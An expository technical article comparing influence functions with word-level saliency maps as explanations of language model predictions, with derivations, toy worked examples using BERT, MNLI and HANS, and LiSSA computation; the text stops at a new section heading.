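# Influence functions as explanations of language model predictions, compared with highlighting input words

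## What does each kind of explanation show?

Researchers have two broad ways to explain why a language model made a particular prediction, such as a label, an answer or the next word. A token-level explanation gives each word of the input text a score for its importance to the prediction. Shown as colours over the words, these scores form a saliency map. An example-based explanation ranks the training examples by their importance to the prediction. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, produce this kind of ranking by estimating how the prediction would have differed if a given example had been left out of the training data.

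The test input is the text whose prediction needs explaining. A training example is one item of the training data, which for a classifier is a text and its label.

### The model and its gradients

A text classifier picks one label from a short fixed list. Many classifiers start from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. A transformer is a neural network that processes all the words of a text together and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. Google had already trained BERT on a large body of general text. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds a final layer with one output per label and continues the training on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. BERT is very small compared with the language models of 2026, which makes it convenient for showing how the methods work.

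The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are about 110 million numbers in the base version of BERT. The parameters and the words of a text determine a probability for each label. The loss measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen label, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over the training examples in many small steps. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes slightly.

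The same loss also has slopes with respect to the input. BERT converts each word, or each piece of a rarer word, into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and each slope measures how the loss responds to a small change in one of those numbers. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) starts from the observation that a prediction depends on both the input text and the parameters. Saliency maps trace the dependence on the text, while influence functions trace the dependence on the parameters and, through them, on the training examples that shaped them.

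### Two tasks and a shortcut

Han and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, the easier of which is sentiment analysis. For this task they used SST-2, a two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It contains sentences from film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative, with about 67,000 for training (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *GLUE*). A typical negative sentence is "we never feel anything for these characters". One or two words are often enough to determine a sentence's label.

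Natural language inference is a harder task. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the standard dataset, MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports and fiction. Paid workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. In one pair, the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" contradicts the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way", though no single word in either sentence creates the contradiction.

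Examples written specifically for a dataset contain artefacts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in the task itself. Contradictions in such datasets often contain the word "not", so a model can score well by answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. One way to look for artefacts is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. A classifier cannot do the task without the premise, so any accuracy above chance must come from artefacts. Wang and colleagues ran this check on their own small diagnostic set and got accuracies of 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance for three labels.

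MNLI contains a word-overlap artefact. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of these, 2,158 were labelled entailment and only 261 were not. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against inferring entailment from overlap, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could handle those 133 with a separate rule about negation.

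To find out whether models had picked up the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS, a diagnostic set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. It has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and covers three versions of the shortcut:

- *Lexical overlap*: the hypothesis reuses words of the premise in any order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced".
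- *Constituent*: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept".

For each version of the shortcut, half the templates produce pairs on which it gives the right answer and half produce pairs on which it fails. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, was nearly perfect on the pairs where entailment was correct and far below chance on the rest. On pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT's accuracy was 0%. These results are strong evidence about the model's behaviour over thousands of pairs, but they don't show whether word overlap produced the answer to any particular pair. Explanations of single predictions are meant to show that.

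### Scores for the words of the input

Gradient times input is among the simplest token-level methods, and Han and colleagues used it for their saliency maps. For a word $t$ with embedding $e(t)$, the score is

$$s(t) = -\,\nabla_{e(t)} \mathcal{L}_{\hat y} \cdot e(t)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the label that the model predicted and $\mathcal{L}_{\hat y}$ is the loss for that label. The loss uses the predicted label instead of the true one because the aim is to explain what the model did, including its mistakes. $\nabla_{e(t)}$ is the slopes of the loss with respect to the numbers in the word's embedding. The dot means multiplying each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adding up the results.

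The score $s(t)$ estimates how much the loss would rise if the embedding of $t$ were shrunk to zero, which is a crude way to delete the word. The estimate would be exact if the loss changed linearly between the real embedding and zero. A positive score therefore marks a word that supports the prediction, because the model would be less confident without it, and a negative score marks a word that counts against the prediction. Han and colleagues then divide every score by the sum of the absolute scores in the text, so that the absolute values add up to 1.

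Take the SST sentence "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", and suppose that a classifier labels it negative. Suppose also that embeddings had only two numbers, that the embedding of "unfulfilling" were (2, −1) and that the slopes there were (−0.3, 0.1). The products are −0.6 and −0.1, their sum is −0.7, and the minus sign in front makes the score +0.7. With equally invented scores for the other words, the explanation would look like this:

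| Word | Raw score (invented) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| handsome | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| but | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| unfulfilling | +0.70 | +0.50 |
| suspense | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| drama | +0.21 | +0.15 |

A reader would see "unfulfilling" in a strong colour for support and "handsome" in a paler colour for opposition. Some versions of the method keep only the size of the gradient, so they would show that "handsome" was important but not that it counted against the prediction.

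The method's weakness is that it approximates the loss with a straight line. The loss of a deep network curves, so the slopes describe it only near the actual input. A word can matter a great deal and still have a slope of zero at that point, a problem that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) discuss in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. The method takes little compute, since one forward and one backward pass through the classifier give the scores for all words.

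Three other token-level methods are often discussed. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a path from an empty baseline text to the real one, so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two. LIME hides different subsets of the words, records the model's output each time, and fits a small linear model whose weights serve as the scores. Attention maps colour words by the weights that the transformer's attention mechanism gives them, although *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites several studies that question reading those weights as reasons for the model's output. Integrated gradients and LIME take more computation than gradient times input. According to *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), integrated gradients repeats the forward and backward runs at every step of the path, while LIME needs a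 new run for every altered text.

These methods usually give each word a single score, which limits them on tasks like inference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" in the claim matters because it also occurs in the evidence, and separate scores for the two words cannot show that they match. Some methods instead score pairs of words or whole spans, but the resulting explanations are more complicated.

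### Examples from the training data

People often justify a decision by pointing to a similar case. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, mentions doctors who cite case studies to support a treatment, and calls similar methods for explaining models "explanation by example". Lipton credits the idea to a 1999 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues on case-based explanation. The method records a trained network's internal activations for every training example, then reports the examples whose activations are closest to those of the test input.

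The most similar case may not make a good explanation. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) write that case-based explanation has advantages in transparency and user acceptance, but that simply presenting the nearest neighbour has shortcomings. The user may not see why that case is relevant, and Cunningham and Nugent argue for choosing cases by how useful they are as explanations.

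A more radical option is to build a model that can make predictions only by comparing a text with training examples. Dallas Card and colleagues built one in 2019, the deep weighted averaging classifier, which labels a text according to the labels of the most similar training examples. The examples given as the explanation are therefore the actual basis of the prediction. Han and colleagues object that such models need a special design and may be less accurate.

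Influence functions work on an ordinary trained classifier without changing it. They rank training examples by their estimated effect on the prediction, so the highest-ranked examples need not be the ones most similar to the input. Madsen and colleagues give an example with invented scores. The model labels the test input "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive. The training review "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy" scores +3.82, and the negative review "loud and thoroughly obnoxious comedy" scores −1.51. The signs work as they do for words. Without the first review in its training data, the model would be less confident that the test input is positive, and without the second it would be more confident. The second review is correctly labelled, so a negative score does not mean that an example is faulty.

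A list of influential training examples can also include some that look irrelevant. Madsen and colleagues note that an influential example may share nothing with the test input except an artefact. If a classifier relies on word overlap between paired sentences, the list would probably contain many pairs that share words but whose subjects are unrelated to the test input. Those pairs would be informative because they would suggest that the classifier relies on overlap.

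### What stays fixed and what varies

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that methods for input features and methods for training data use the same few techniques and differ mainly in what they apply them to. For example, one can delete a word and run the model again, or delete a training example and train the model again. LIME fits a linear model to the presence or absence of words, and datamodels do the same with training examples. But running a classifier again takes a fraction of a second, while leave-one-out retraining requires a complete new training run for every example tested. Influence functions exist largely to avoid that retraining.

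| | Token-level explanation | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which words of the test input does the prediction depend on? | Which training examples moved the model towards or away from the prediction? |
| Held fixed | The trained model | The test input |
| Varied | The words of the test input, or their embeddings | The weight of a training example, and through it the parameters |
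| Unit shown | A word or word piece with a score | A whole training example with a score |
| Access needed | Gradients for gradient times input; outputs alone can be enough for LIME | Parameters, gradients and the training data |

Saliency maps and influence lists answer different questions, so they can differ without either being wrong. A saliency map may show that "not" drove a prediction of contradiction, but it doesn't show where the model learned that association. An influence list for the same prediction may consist of training examples of contradictions that contain "not", without marking the word in the test input. Someone who can only send texts to a company's model and read the replies cannot compute an influence score (see the last row of the table).

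### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome, because it makes the prediction seem more trustworthy when nobody knows its real basis.

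An explanation can help users without being faithful to how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent what drove the model.

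HANS illustrates the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. Suppose BERT correctly answers "entailment" for a sentence pair in the passive voice, but does so because of word overlap. A saliency map that highlighted "was" and "by" would seem plausible to a linguist but would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation would point to the overlap, and it would look unconvincing because the model's reason was poor.

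Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. So does comparing highlights with words that human annotators have marked, as in the hate-speech benchmark that the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists among tests of plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention. For a saliency map, the usual check is to erase the top-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a definition with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Masking words can violate the second condition. BERT's original training included texts with masked words, but fine-tuning on film reviews normally does not, so a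 strange output for a masked review may be due more to the mask than to the missing word.

Han and colleagues describe gradient-based maps as locally faithful by construction, and influence functions as faithful "in a sense". The maps are faithful only in a narrow way, because a gradient is exact only for tiny changes to an embedding, while readers want to know about whole words. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that any method is faithful. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. The relevant test for an influence score is to remove the example from the training data, retrain the model, and check whether the prediction moves in the estimated direction and by roughly the estimated amount.

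## How does an influence function score a training example?

Scoring 10,000 training examples by leave-one-out retraining would take 10,000 extra training runs. An influence function replaces those runs with a derivative, the rate at which the test loss would change if an example counted slightly more or less in training. Linear extrapolation from that rate estimates the effect of deleting the example.

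Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how much a few odd data points can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" to examine how robust the estimator is to small changes. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a fitted regression line. It combines the point's residual (its distance from the fitted line) with the variances of the residuals and of the predicted values. The usual reference for the general formula is Cook and Weisberg's textbook *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

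Statisticians mostly used influence functions on small datasets, in one case with a 10-parameter model and 24 data points. Machine learning researchers rarely used them until *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to image classifiers and other modern models.

### From deletion to a derivative

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples, each a text with its label, and let $\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

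$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)\right]$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which leaves the model that training would produce without $z$. At values in between, $z$ still counts, but less than the other examples.

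At the lowest point of a smooth function all slopes are zero, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i, \hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

A small increase in $\epsilon$ disturbs this balance in two ways. It adds a bit more of the gradient of $z$, and it moves the parameters, which changes the slopes of the average loss. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at $\hat\theta$, describes how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. The sum has to stay at zero, so the two disturbances must cancel:

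$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)$$

The negative gradient is the direction in which the loss on $z$ falls fastest. The inverse Hessian adjusts that direction for the rest of the training data. The parameters shift a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but barely shift where it curves steeply, because even a small move there would noticeably raise the loss on the other examples.

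The chain rule then carries the shift in the parameters over to the test input. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ for the loss on the test input. Its rate of change is its own gradient multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)$$

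Deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the estimated change in the test loss is $-1/n$ times this rate. The minus signs cancel, and the influence score is what remains apart from the factor $1/n$:

$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta), \qquad \text{estimated change in test loss on deleting } z = \frac{I(z)}{n}$$

*Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the chain rule works for any differentiable measurement of the model's outputs, so an influence function can target measurements other than the loss. The main difficulty in practice is the inverse Hessian, because the full matrix is far too large to compute for a model of BERT's size.

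### The sign and the label

With the score written this way, a supporting example gets a positive number, because deleting it would raise the test loss. The sign varies between papers. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, so their number is negative for a supporting example. *RelatIF* (2020) and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) write the score without the minus sign, as above, and Han and colleagues get the same result by defining their score as minus the derivative. Han and colleagues also rescale the scores for each test input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their numbers measure how unusual an example's influence is rather than how far the loss would move.

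The formula contains two losses, which can use different labels. The loss on a training example always uses its label in the training data, because the model learned from that label. The loss on the test input can use either the true label or the label the model predicted. If the prediction is wrong and the loss uses the true label, a positive score marks a training example that pushed the model away from the answer it gave. Explaining that answer requires the examples that pushed the model towards it, so Han and colleagues use the loss on the predicted label, as they do for their saliency maps.

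With only two labels, choosing the predicted label instead of the true one reverses the ranking of training examples when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of 0.2 and the wrong label 0.8. Any parameter change that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so the two test gradients point in opposite directions. The scores for the predicted label are then −1/4 times the scores for the true label. With three labels, the rankings still differ, but they are no longer the reverse of each other, because an example that counts against "entailment" may favour either "neutral" or "contradiction".

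One of Koh and Liang's experiments shows how much the choice of label in the loss matters. They trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, after removing all but four of the children from the training data. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one test child whom the model wrongly expected to be readmitted, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Koh and Liang used the loss on the true label, so the training child who had not been readmitted scored strongly positive and the other three strongly negative. These scores suit a developer who wants to know which data harmed the model. Someone asking why the model expected a readmission would use the loss on the predicted label, which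 would give the three readmitted children positive scores because they supported that prediction.

### A worked example with three numbers

The simplest model with an influence function is an average. Fitting a single parameter $\theta$ to the training values 1, 2 and 6, with half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$, as the loss, gives their mean, 3. The gradient for a value $x$ is $\theta - x$ and the second derivative is always 1, so the Hessian and its inverse are both 1.

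If the test value is 1, its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-3)^2 = 2$ and its gradient is $3 - 1 = 2$. Each training value's score is therefore 2 times its gradient, and dividing the score by $n = 3$ gives the estimated effect of deleting that value.

| Deleted value | Gradient | Influence score | Estimated change in test loss | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +4 | +1.33 | +2.5 |
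| 2 | +1 | +2 | +0.67 | +1.125 |
| 6 | −3 | −6 | −2 | −1.875 |

The scores have the right signs, because 1 and 2 hold the estimate down near the test value, while 6 pulls it away. Their order is also right, but their sizes are wrong. The true effect of deleting 1 is almost twice as large as its score.

Part of the error is in the estimated change to the parameter. Removing 6 shifts the mean from 3 to 1.5, but the formula estimates 2. All three estimated shifts are too small by a factor of 3/2 because the formula uses the curvature of the full training set, which includes the deleted value's contribution. Without that contribution, the curvature is lower and the mean shifts further. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this in regression models by multiplying the shift by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, its share of the curvature in the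 relevant direction. Each of the three values has a leverage of 1/3, which gives the factor of 3/2.

The rest of the error comes from approximating the test loss, which is a parabola, with a straight line. Correcting the parameter shifts changes the straight-line estimates to +2, +1 and −3. The first two improve, but the estimate for 6 gets worse. Its original value of −2 was close to the truth only because two errors partly cancelled.

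Leverage also indicates when influence functions are likely to be inaccurate. In ordinary regression, the examples' leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With one parameter and a million examples, the correction is negligible. Rubinstein and Hopkins find that when there are at least as many parameters as examples, influence functions often underestimate the effect of deletion, even in logistic regression.

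A Newton step avoids this part of the error by using the Hessian of the remaining data, and for a quadratic loss like the one above it finds the new parameters exactly. However, it needs a new inverse Hessian for every deletion, while the influence function uses one for all of them. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves that, for logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs, the influence function's typical error in the parameters after removing one example is roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times the Newton step's, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The proof covers models with far fewer parameters than examples. BERT has far more parameters than fine-tuning examples, so the result at most suggests that the influence function could be much less accurate than the Newton step there too.

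The scores in the table add up to zero because the training gradients cancel at the minimum. Supporting examples therefore always come with opposing ones, and the scores cannot be shares of the prediction, unlike integrated gradients scores, which divide an output among words. The estimated effect of several deletions is the sum of their individual estimates, and this total can be far from the true effect. The estimated increase in test loss from deleting both 1 and 2 is 2, but refitting to the one remaining value, 6, raises the loss by 10.5.

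### Influence and resemblance

A training example can look very much like the test input and have little influence on it. Koh and Liang show why with logistic regression, where the score splits into separate factors. The input $x$ is a list of features, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the model gives label $y$ the probability $\sigma(y\,\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With $\hat y$ as the predicted label of the test input, and with positive meaning support,

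$$I(z) = \hat y\,y \;\cdot\; \sigma(-\hat y\,\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}) \;\cdot\; \sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x) \;\cdot\; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$$

The product $\hat y\,y$ is +1 if the training label agrees with the prediction and −1 if it does not. The next factor is the probability the model assigns to the label it did not predict for the test input. This probability is the same for every training example, so it scales all the scores without changing their order.

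The factor $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ measures how badly the model fits the training example. It equals 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the example's label, so it is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 0.9 when it is 10%. All else being equal, the second example has 90 times the influence of the first.

What remains is $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$. Without the inverse Hessian this would be $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$, an ordinary measure of resemblance that for word features counts the words in common. The Hessian for this model is

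$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i\,(1 - p_i)\;x_i x_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the label +1 for training example $i$. Each training example adds curvature in the direction of its own features, and it adds most when the model is unsure of its label. Multiplying by the inverse therefore discounts features that many other examples already pin down.

An invented set of 1,000 film reviews shows the size of these effects. The model has two features, the presence of "film" and the presence of "unfulfilling", and no constant term. In the training set, 300 of the 500 reviews with "film" are negative, as are 18 of the 20 with "unfulfilling". No training review contains both words, and the other 480 contain neither. The fitted model gives a review with only the first word a 60% chance of being negative, and one with only the second a 90% chance. The test review contains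 both words, and the model gives it a 93% chance of being negative.

The curvature is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ for "film" and $0.02 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.0018$ for "unfulfilling". The inverses are about 8.3 and 556.

| Training review | Words in common | Misfit | $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x$ | Influence score | Change after refitting, × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with "film" | 1 | 0.4 | 8.3 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
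| Positive, with "film" | 1 | 0.6 | 8.3 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Negative, with "unfulfilling" | 1 | 0.1 | 556 | +3.8 | +4.0 |
| Positive, with "unfulfilling" | 1 | 0.9 | 556 | −34.5 | −35.1 |

The four kinds of review are tied on words in common, but their influence differs by a factor of up to 150. A negative review with "unfulfilling" has more influence than one with "film", even though the model fits the "unfulfilling" review better, because only 20 reviews determine the weight of the rarer word. A positive review with "unfulfilling" has the most influence because the word is rare and the model fits the review badly. Such a review might be subtle or mislabeled, and the score does not distinguish the two. With 1,000 reviews and two parameters, the estimates are also much closer to the results of refitting than they were for the three numbers.

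In this toy model, the sign of a score depends only on whether the labels agree, but that is no longer true when features overlap. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and compared the full score with versions that each lacked a factor. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and any two images therefore have a positive resemblance. In the full score, many of the 7s were harmful. Without the misfit factor, many images that hardly mattered seemed influential.

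A correctly labeled training image can make a test prediction worse because the model relies partly on each of several features that usually occur together. Suppose two strokes tend to appear together in 7s, and one training image of a 7 has a lot of the second stroke and little of the first. Giving that image more weight in training makes the model rely more on the second stroke and less on the first. The model then assigns a lower probability of being a 7 to a test image that has only the first stroke.

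The misfit factor has a counterpart in deep networks, where an example's gradient generally shrinks as the model becomes confident of the right label. A few unusual examples with large gradients can therefore rank near the top of many lists of influential examples. To prevent this, Sindlinger and colleagues divide the influence score by the size of the curvature-adjusted gradients. This normalised influence measures how well two gradients align, regardless of their size.

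### Convexity and convergence

The derivation assumes that the average training loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Convexity ensures that the Hessian has an inverse and that retraining has only one possible result. Reaching the minimum makes the slopes zero at the start. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights meets both conditions. Even then, only the derivative is exact, and using it to estimate the effect of fully deleting an example is still an approximation, as the three numbers show.

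BERT meets neither condition, since its loss is not convex and developers often stop fine-tuning before the loss has settled. The formula does not require strict convexity, however. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) proves that an invertible Hessian at the trained parameters is enough for a unique nearby solution to exist and to move as the formula describes. But this result applies only near the parameters of one trained model. A fresh training run on a non-convex loss may reach very different parameters, with or without the deleted example.

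The Hessian of a neural network may not be invertible. It has no inverse if the curvature is zero in any direction. If the curvature in a direction is very small, its inverse is very large, so a slight overlap between two gradients in that direction could dominate the score. If the curvature is negative, the inverse reverses the sign of that direction's contribution. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a curvature of 0.001 becomes 0.011, and its inverse falls from 1,000 to about 91. A curvature of −0.005 becomes +0.005.

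Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), the damped version is always invertible and tends to work well in practice.

Damping changes what the score measures. Koh and Liang's version replaces the loss with a bowl-shaped approximation centred on the trained parameters and adds a penalty for moving away from them. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the parameters closer to their trained values. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the curvature stops mattering and the examples are ranked by plain gradient similarity. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard repairs move the score away from the leave-one-out effect it is meant to estimate. Because the explanation depends on $\lambda$, two people who damp differently can get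 different lists of training examples for the same prediction.

Incomplete training distorts the ranking less. Koh and Liang consider a model that is close to a minimum but has not reached it, and calculate where a single Newton step would take it after the weight of $z$ changes. The step is approximately the sum of two parts. One is the influence of $z$. The other comes from the slope that remained when training stopped, and it is the same whichever example changes weight, so it does not alter the order of the examples. It can still distort a comparison with the original model. A retrained model may have a lower test loss even though the deleted example had a positive score, because further training would have lowered the loss anyway.

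## How is the score computed for a transformer?

BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ entries and would take up 48 million gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Koh and Liang note that building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters. For BERT-Base, that is more than 10²⁴ operations. All practical methods therefore work without the full matrix.

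### Hessian-vector products

An influence score doesn't need the inverse Hessian itself, only its product with a gradient. A simpler product is $Hv$, the Hessian times a vector $v$, which measures how the gradient changes when the parameters move slightly in the direction $v$. For a small step $h$,

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta + hv) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)}{h}$$

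Both gradients are lists of 110 million numbers, so there is no need to build the full matrix. Neural network libraries can also compute the product exactly by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and $v$. For one training example, this takes about as long as computing a gradient.

The order of the multiplications saves even more work. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the score can be written as

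$$I(z) = s_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta), \qquad s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$$

The vector $s_{\text{test}}$ depends on the test input but not on the training example, so it has to be computed only once per test input. Scoring each training example then takes only that example's gradient and a dot product. For 10,000 training examples, this means solving one linear system instead of 10,000.

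Finding $s_{\text{test}}$ means solving $H s = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ using only Hessian-vector products. The standard technique, conjugate gradients, minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}t^\top H t - t^\top \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ over vectors $t$. The minimum is where $Ht$ equals the test gradient. Each step requires a pass through the whole training set, and Koh and Liang found that a method based on random samples was much faster.

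### LiSSA, line by line

That method is LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, which Naman Agarwal and colleagues developed for optimisation. It rests on a series for the inverse of a number $h$ between 0 and 2:

$$\frac{1}{h} = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$$

For $h = 0.5$ the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2. Each total is the previous one multiplied by $1-h$, plus 1. The same recursion works with a matrix in place of $h$ and the test gradient $v$ in place of 1. With damping $\lambda$ and a scaling constant $\alpha$, in the form given by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, it runs as follows:

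1. Set $r_0 = v$.
2. Draw a few training examples at random and compute $\tilde{H} r_{j-1}$, where $\tilde{H}$ is the Hessian of their average loss. (Grosse and colleagues use the Gauss–Newton matrix here.)
3. Set $r_j = v + r_{j-1} - \alpha(\tilde{H} r_{j-1} + \lambda r_{j-1})$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, the recursion depth.
5. Multiply the final vector by $\alpha$ to get the estimate of $s_{\text{test}}$.

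Scaling keeps the series from diverging. With a curvature of 3 and no scaling, the running totals would be 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they approach 1/0.3, and multiplying by 0.1 gives the correct inverse, 1/3. Damping handles directions in which the curvature is zero or negative, where the totals would otherwise grow without limit.

The depth matters most for nearly flat directions, whose totals converge slowly. After $J$ rounds, such a direction has a weight of at most about $\alpha J$, however large its true inverse curvature, so stopping early has much the same effect as extra damping.

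Koh and Liang tested the recursion on a model trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They averaged ten runs of 5,000 rounds each and drew one image per round, which made 50,000 draws in total, fewer than the number of training images. Even a single run was enough to identify the most influential images, though its scores were noisier.

Han and colleagues applied LiSSA to BERT-Base. They fine-tuned only the last 4 of its 12 layers and the final classifier, froze the word embeddings and the other layers, and used 10,000 training examples per task. They set the damping to 0.003, the scaling factor to 10,000 (an $\alpha$ of 1/10,000) and the depth to 2,500, with one run and eight examples per round. Scoring all 10,000 examples for one test input took about 10 minutes on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics processor (GPU), so 50 test inputs would take more than eight hours.

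Han and colleagues chose the damping so that the recursion would converge in a reasonable time, and they checked that it did. Their settings suggest that the damping was much heavier than the value 0.003 implies. If $\lambda$ were added before scaling, as in step 3, the error in a flat direction would shrink by a factor of only 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁷ per round, and 2,500 rounds would be far too few. Convergence is plausible if $\lambda$ is added after scaling, which is equivalent to adding 0.003 × 10,000 = 30 before scaling. All directions with a curvature well below 30 would then get nearly the same weight, and in those directions the score would be little more than a dot product of gradients.

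### Using only some of the layers

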